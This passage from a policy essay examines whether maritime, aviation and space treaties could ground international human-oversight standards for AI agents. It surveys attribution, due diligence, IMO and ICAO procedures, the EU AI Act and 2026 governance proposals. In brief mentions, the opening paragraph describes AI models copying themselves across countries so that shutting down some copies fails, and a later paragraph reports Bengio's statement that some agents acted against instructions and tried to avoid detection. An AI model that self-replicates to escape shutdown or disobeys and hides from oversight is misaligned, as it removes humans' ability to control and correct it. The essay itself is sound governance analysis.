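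Copies that nobody can locate are a more serious problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If an agent spread to private computers in twenty countries, each government might have to act once it learned of the copy on its territory, but none would have a clear duty to lead the search. Shutting down nineteen copies might achieve nothing if the twentieth kept running.

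### An operator nobody can find

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that traces legal personality for non-humans from Roman associations through corporations to Hindu idols and rivers. In every case, the law worked through human officeholders who could be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position.

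If D cannot establish who ran the agent, it cannot attribute the attack to any state. The location of the servers is not enough. Due diligence still partly helps D, because B must act even if the operator is unknown. If B acts promptly when D calls, the outage ends, but D has no claim against B for the losses already suffered.

Physical craft are easier to deal with. A ship without a valid flag has no nationality, so its owner cannot rely on a flag state's protection when another state's officials board it. D can refuse an unidentified aircraft permission to enter its airspace, but stopping one that enters anyway is dangerous, and ICAO is still working on the rules for interception. Space law offers the best remedy for a victim on the ground. If D can identify the satellite, the launching state must pay for the damage, even if the company that operated it has dissolved and its managers have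 disappeared.

Tech Policy Press' *A wakeup call for governance of multiagent AI interactions* compares agents with ships that broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System. Most agents are "virtually invisible" by comparison, which is an argument for giving them identifiers. But identifiers have limits. A ship still appears on radar if its crew switches off the transmitter, whereas an agent that hides its identifier may look like ordinary internet traffic.

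### Does existing law assume that people are in control?

Reed and colleagues argue that current regulation depends on three assumptions that autonomous AI weakens. The first is that a regulated company understands and can control the risks of its own activities. The second is that people make the decisions, so other people can recognise competent work without a precise standard. The third is that the company can explain a failure afterwards. Accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control, but an AI supply chain divides these between developer and user. They examined British and EU regulation, not treaties, but their criticism also fits due diligence, which likewise depends on what a state knew and what it could do.

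Others think existing rules already cover agents. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* holds that governments using or regulating agents must already respect sovereignty, prevent cross-border harm and protect human rights, though it admits that enforcement is weak and liability is unclear.

Regulators have also rejected autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority answered that anyone who deploys such a system is responsible for using its output. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, similarly prevents defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence.

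Both sides are right about different rules. Autonomy hardly affects a rule that depends only on whose activity caused the result, such as absolute liability for a falling satellite or attribution to a ministry. It makes due diligence and fault-based liability for damage in orbit difficult to apply, because a court has to decide what a careful state or operator would have foreseen and done. Just Security's claim that agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state" is wrong for agents that a state's own organs deploy.

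The distinction is less sharp in practice. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators are often lenient with companies that followed official guidance, which turns a strict duty to achieve a result into something closer to due diligence. Strict liability can also weaken in international claims. The Soviet Union was absolutely liable for Cosmos 954 but paid only half of what Canada claimed.

The existing rule on state responsibility works, and rewriting it could make matters worse. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* proposes a treaty clause that would make states responsible for autonomous cyber operations, with one exception. A state would not be responsible if its system had scored highly enough for human control when deployed and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The score combines how well the state can understand, predict, override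 and audit the system with how much time it has to intervene. These factors are useful to measure, though the paper calls their weights illustrative. The exception is a mistake, because existing law holds a state responsible even when its organs exceed their authority, while the clause would give it a new defence when its agent did something unplanned.

Reed and colleagues would also keep existing regulation. They conclude that its basic tools still fit, provided that it covers the AI supply chain and requires monitoring of systems as they run. They suggest judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This test works well for the freight agent. A booking clerk who kept sending requests to a failing system would plainly be careless, so by this standard the agent's conduct was careless too.

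The human standard is less useful for satellites, since no person could plan more than 200,000 avoidance manoeuvres in six months. O'Keefe and colleagues report a proposal that would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for humans and AI systems in the same activity. Regulators could try this for ships and aircraft, because they know how many there are and investigate serious accidents, but nobody has comparable figures for AI booking agents.

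## Whether these rules could anchor international oversight standards

Governments that want an international standard of oversight for AI agents could write one from nothing, or they could build on the rules they already follow for ships, aircraft and satellites. The argument for building on existing rules has four premises:

1. States already accept duties to keep someone in charge of autonomous machines and to supervise the companies that run them.
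2. These duties share a common core.
3. That core fits AI agents.
4. Existing organisations can turn it into technical rules and check whether states comply.

If all four are true, governments can skip agreeing on principles, one of the hardest parts of treaty-making, and start on the details.

### What states have accepted

States have accepted such duties for vehicles. The Chicago Convention has 193 parties, and Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, counts more than 110 parties to the Outer Space Treaty. The United States has never joined UNCLOS but treats most of its navigation rules as customary law.

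Governments accepted these duties to deal with particular dangers, such as collisions at sea or debris falling from orbit. Joining SOLAS, for example, did not commit a government to supervising software that books freight. The only duty broad enough to cover such software is due diligence, and several governments doubt that it applies to cyber operations. Supporters of basing oversight standards on these rules can therefore point to an accepted way of handling dangerous machines, but they cannot claim that states are already bound to handle every AI agent that way.

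A state can also accept a duty and be slow to carry it out. The United States joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and has owed "continuing supervision" of private space activities ever since. ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce releases mission authorization proposal* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 the US government released a draft system for activities that no agency yet regulates, such as satellite servicing, debris removal and lunar missions. The country with the largest space industry has left this gap for almost sixty years, so a duty to supervise AI agents would probably achieve little without detailed rules and outside checks.

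### How well the common core fits

Several elements recur in the regimes for ships, aircraft and satellites, such as a responsible person, a way to stop the machine, and records. Only the MASS Code includes them all, and it is voluntary. The full set is therefore more a description of good practice than a rule that states have consented to. Drafters can borrow good practice as easily as law, but governments would still have to agree to it.

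The International Institute of Space Law's working group has tried a similar translation. It took the subjects on which ICAO adopts standards, listed in Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, and asked what each would mean for AI on spacecraft. Logbooks became digital records of every operation and decision. Crew licences became certificates for the people who develop, operate and maintain the AI. The aircraft register became a register of space objects that describes what the AI does, its operating limits and whom to contact. All of this would suit an AI agent on a rented server just as well. Other subjects translated badly, such as customs and immigration procedures, which became protocols for interplanetary missions. Rules about records and qualified people seem to carry over to software much more easily than rules about places.

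The core also assumes that somebody knows who the operator is, so it offers almost nothing against an agent whose operator nobody can find.

### How ship-safety rules become binding

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can change most of SOLAS without waiting for national parliaments. A proposed amendment must reach all parties at least six months before the committee considers it. Every party may vote, and adoption requires two-thirds of those present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present. The committee then sets a deadline for objections, and governments that do not object by then are treated as having accepted. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every party that did not object.

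This procedure, called tacit acceptance, replaced one that had failed. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment expressly. IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force.

In May 2026, for example, delegations from 125 parties unanimously adopted amendments on radio communications and safety information, according to IMO. The amendments will bind from 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by 1 July 2027. The committee had approved the drafts in June 2025, so going from agreed draft to binding rule would take about two and a half years. A mandatory MASS Code would probably follow the same path.

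Because tonnage counts, a handful of governments with large registers, such as Liberia and Panama, could block an amendment.

Tacit acceptance also cannot help if governments refuse to adopt a rule. In October 2025, IMO's environment committee met to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which the United States strongly opposed. The committee adjourned the session for a year without adopting it. New radio equipment costs a government very little, while a charge on emissions affects its whole economy. Oversight rules for AI could resemble either one, depending on what they would cost the countries with the leading AI companies.

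UNCLOS extends the reach of IMO's rules. Because it requires flag states to conform to "generally accepted" international regulations, a state that is party to UNCLOS but not to SOLAS may still have to apply SOLAS standards. These standards are almost certainly generally accepted, since the parties to SOLAS register about 99% of the world's merchant tonnage. A future AI treaty could use similar wording and leave technical bodies to write the standards. States' obligations would then grow as the standards gained acceptance, without anyone amending the treaty. Some governments would dislike this because they could not know in advance what they were agreeing to.

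IMO's audits of its member states became mandatory in 2016. The auditors check whether a government has put its treaty duties into national law and has the staff to enforce them. IMO's Assembly recently asked the safety and environment committees to study the lessons from 11 audits completed between 2022 and 2024. Port inspections put more direct pressure on shipowners, because inspectors can detain a substandard ship whatever its flag. Regional groups of port authorities also publish rankings of flag states.

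IMO also audits some private rule-makers. Classification societies write the detailed construction rules for large tankers and bulk carriers, and IMO checks whether those rules achieve the goals it has set. It found ten failings in the rules of one society, Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, and a follow-up audit in 2025 concluded that the society had corrected all ten. This arrangement may be the most useful precedent for AI. Governments have trouble keeping enough experts to write technical rules for software, but they could agree on goals, let industry or standards bodies write the tests, and have an international team audit them.

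### How aviation standards bind, and who checks

ICAO's Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. They take effect within three months, or longer if the Council allows it, unless a majority of member states register disapproval. A state that does not comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the Council has amended the standard.

Opting out is easier under ICAO than under SOLAS, because a state can depart from an ICAO standard years after it took effect. But other states don't have to recognise an aircraft's airworthiness certificate or its crew's licences unless the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum. A country that regulates too loosely therefore risks its airlines being unable to fly abroad.

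ICAO began auditing states' safety oversight in 1999. It has no power to fine anyone, but its published finding on Thailand gave other governments a reason to act. Early in 2015, ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights. ICAO published its concern in June, and in December the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand, which prevented its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The US downgrade lasted until 2025.

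Checking regulators in this way also takes far less work than checking machines. An international body could not inspect millions of AI agents, but it could check whether each government licenses operators, employs inspectors who understand the technology and acts on complaints. ICAO and IMO set rules for nearly all the world's airlines and merchant ships with small staffs. *The Time for International Space Traffic Management Is Now* (McClintock, Ligor and colleagues, 2023), a summary of research by the think tank RAND, reports that ICAO had 908 staff in 2021 and IMO had 320.

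Neither organisation, however, has a mandate to regulate AI in general. ICAO deals with civil aviation and IMO with shipping, so they could cover agents only in those fields. That might be enough for the freight agent that shut down a port's booking system. IMO already requires ports to exchange certain ship data electronically and publishes guidelines on cyber risk, so it could plausibly write rules for agents that connect to port systems. Another body would have to cover agents that trade shares or answer a hospital's mail.

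### Licences instead of standards in space

The ITU sets binding rules on radio frequencies and associated orbital positions, but no organisation can adopt any other binding technical standards for satellites. States carry out their treaty duties through national licences, whose conditions vary widely.

In 2019, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) adopted voluntary guidelines meant to make practice more uniform. Officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying and do not treat the guidelines as obligations. The committee works by consensus, which is becoming harder to reach. Space4Peace's *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* (2026) describes how disputes over long-established wording strained the process at a 2026 subcommittee meeting.

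One advantage of licensing for AI is that a government can add a human oversight condition to the next licence it issues without asking other governments. If the main space powers required similar tests and logs, they would build a common practice that a treaty could later adopt. But a licence only works as a safeguard if the company cannot easily get a laxer one in another country, which is harder to ensure for software than for satellites.

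### Objections and replies

IMO regulates companies as well as ships. Its safety management code, which SOLAS makes mandatory for most merchant ships, requires a company to hold its own certificate before operating them. The company must also have procedures for reporting accidents, carry out internal audits, and name a "designated person ashore" with direct access to top management. Aviation's operator certificate works in a similar way. An AI operator could hold a certificate of this kind and name a person whom foreign authorities could reach at any hour. Critics can argue that rules built around a craft don't fit software, which has no hull to survey. This is true of inspections, because an agent never has to dock. Any check would have to take place where agents need access, such as cloud providers, payment networks and booking systems.

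Lenient countries could compete for AI business as some registries compete for ships. Shipping rules have contained this problem, but not solved it, by letting port states inspect foreign ships and give no better treatment to ships from countries outside the treaty. A country could similarly require any agent that deals with its ports or banks to meet its standard, wherever the operator is based. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a related option, in which middle powers open their markets only to agents that comply with certain standards. This would work against companies that want customers, but it would not stop an operator who only wanted to break in.

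The mandatory MASS Code is not due until 2032, which is a long time in AI. However, the May amendments suggest that most of the delay comes from writing rules and gaining experience, since an amendment can become binding less than two years after adoption. IMO can also update some rules faster. SOLAS amendments normally take effect only every four years, but IMO exempts its dangerous goods code from that cycle, and governments may apply the latest changes to that code voluntarily from January 2027, a year early. A standard for AI agents could keep its goals in the treaty and put numbers, such as response times, in an annex that experts revise every year. Models would still change several times between revisions, so the annex should specify results rather than techniques.

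The civil rules exclude warships and military aircraft, and governments may well put some of their most dangerous agents to military use. Building on the main rules written for AI would not close this gap, because they also exclude the armed forces. The talks on autonomous weapons have to address military agents, though they might not produce a binding text.

### Rules written for software

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed binding text on human oversight of AI. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risks,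 autonomy and context. The Act also requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, compared with the MASS Code's minimum of 30 days.

Article 14 has a great advantage as an anchor because it covers software itself. It can also apply to foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output. Reed and colleagues explain that developers who follow the EU's technical standards, once these exist, are presumed to comply with the Act. The Act sets goals and the standards provide detailed rules, much as in shipping regulation.

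But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The Act leaves most equipment for ships and aircraft to separate EU rules and does not apply to military systems. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the high-risk duties had been delayed and will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for others. By then the mandatory MASS Code will be less than four years away, so the Act is not as far ahead of the Code as it seems. As a regional law, the Act also cannot oblige China or the United States to supervise anything, though it may influence companies based there.

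The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind states directly, and countries outside Europe may join. It requires parties to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks, and to have a system for managing those risks. It does not specify who must be able to stop an AI system or how fast. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities but have more freedom in how they address the risks from private companies. National defence is outside its scope. The convention was not in force as of late October 2026. Its strongest feature as a basis for international standards is a regular conference of the parties, which could work out what "oversight" means for agents once the convention applies.

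The UN Commission on International Trade Law took a narrower approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the two parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose. According to an account cited by Reed and colleagues, an exception applies when the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Suppose the freight agent mistakenly books 400 berths for one ship. The company would normally have to honour its agent's bookings, but the port could hardly insist on payment for all 400, because its staff should have noticed the mistake.

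The model law binds nobody until a national parliament enacts it, and it covers contracts, so the port could not use it to claim compensation for its nine-hour outage. It also requires no human oversight, but its attribution rule is clearer than anything in the transport treaties and gives the user a reason to watch the agent. A general standard could combine that rule with the MASS Code's requirements for limits, stopping and records, since the two address different parts of the problem.

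### Agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes that states build agents that refuse to breach a designated treaty. To check that a rival is keeping an AI treaty, a state would have to see what the rival tells its agents to do, which could reveal military or commercial secrets. If the agents refused instructions that would breach the treaty, inspectors might not need to see the instructions.

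They would still need a way to confirm that the agents running in another country's ministries were the ones its government had shown them. Checking this may be easier than reading every order, but it is also intrusive, and a state could cheat by keeping a second set of agents.

An agent would also have to interpret the treaty. The article suggests that it could apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or that states could write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle doubtful cases. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a related method for domestic law, in which an agent predicts what a court would decide. International courts decide few cases, and none has yet ruled on what due diligence requires for AI agents, so an agent would have little basis for predicting their decisions. Workshop participants also worried that automatic compliance could apply some rules more strictly than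 anyone had expected.

The idea therefore suits clear prohibitions much better than open-ended standards. An agent can refuse to fly into a country's airspace without authorisation, but it can't easily decide whether its government has shown "due regard" for other states.

### A traffic authority for space

The International Institute of Space Law's report proposes a Space Traffic Management Authority modelled on ICAO and IMO. States would first write national standards, then make bilateral agreements to share data. The International Organization for Standardization would then draft technical standards for avoiding collisions and for using AI on satellites. Finally, a treaty would create the authority, with a technical subcommittee to refine the standards and a legal subcommittee to make them binding. According to the report, differing national interests and a reluctance to give up sovereignty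 make this very difficult at present. The report describes a patchwork of national and regional rules as more feasible in the short term, though less consistent.

RAND's researchers drew a similar proposal from the history of shipping and aviation, and suggested holding an international convention within five years. Experts at their workshops judged such an organisation advisable in all nine European ratings, but feasible in none of the nine American ratings, seven of which were negative. The samples are tiny, but the split matters because the researchers consider the support of the United States, China and Russia essential.

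Sandler makes a more modest proposal, a regular conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later agreements between the parties help determine what a treaty means, so a conference could define vague terms without amending the text or asking legislatures to ratify anything. It might agree that "continuing supervision" of a satellite that steers itself includes testing each software update and keeping logs. Sandler points to the climate conferences, which have produced a large body of rules and guidance even though emissions have not fallen fast enough. A conference seems the most realistic of the space proposals, because states would be clarifying a duty they already have. If it worked by consensus, however, any government could block an interpretation it disliked.

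### The 2026 proposals for AI standards bodies

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also proposed shared incident reporting, and the oversight body could have UN backing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

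The UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI the next day. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that some agents had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluation and verification.

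ICAO's aviation standards could help with Bengio's request straight away. They define an accident and a serious incident, and require the state where an accident happens to investigate it. A similar definition for agents would have to cover harm that leaves no wreckage, such as a port system that stops responding.

AI companies are also planning their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The plan follows the example of FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA works under a government agency that can overrule it, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The companies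 had wanted federal oversight too, until the plan for it lost support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the new body would lack what makes FINRA's rules hard to ignore. McClintock and colleagues similarly found that industry efforts alone were unlikely to produce agreed standards that commercial spaceflight companies actually apply.

Most of these proposals concentrate on testing powerful models before release, while the transport regimes concentrate on supervising machines in use. The freight agent shows why supervision matters too. Its model might have passed every test for dangerous capabilities and still flooded the port with requests, because the harm came from an ordinary task, with no limit on requests and nobody on duty. An international body that only tested models would leave this kind of accident to national law.

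### What the United States, China and the EU want

The United States opposes broad international rules. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that President Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement relying mainly on self-regulation.

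Neither China nor the United States joined the September call for an oversight body, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reports. China favours international institutions in which it would have a leading role. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, China and the United States both signed a statement calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* lists 86 countries as signatories and notes that the text has no binding commitments, which is probably why so many countries signed it.

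The EU wants the most from international oversight. It welcomed the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a European Union (2025) statement, and has since used the dialogue to argue that self-assessment and voluntary disclosure are not enough. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU asked for traceability, certification and ways to audit high-risk systems. The EU also argued that existing frameworks do not yet adequately address the accountability and control of AI agents. This directly challenges the premise that the existing core fits agents, although the EU's requests are close to what ships and aircraft already need.

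At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to create a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework to include all countries.

A treaty on AI in general is therefore unlikely to bind the two largest AI powers soon. Anchoring oversight standards in existing rules has a better chance where those rules apply, because the United States and China both belong to IMO and ICAO and regularly accept their safety rules. Both countries could accept a requirement that a remotely operated ship keep logs and have a working override as another technical amendment. The emissions vote shows that a large state will still fight a rule it considers expensive or political, even in a technical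 body. Drafters who want American and Chinese support would do well to start with measures that shipowners, airlines and insurers already want, such as common incident reports and a contact who can be reached by phone.
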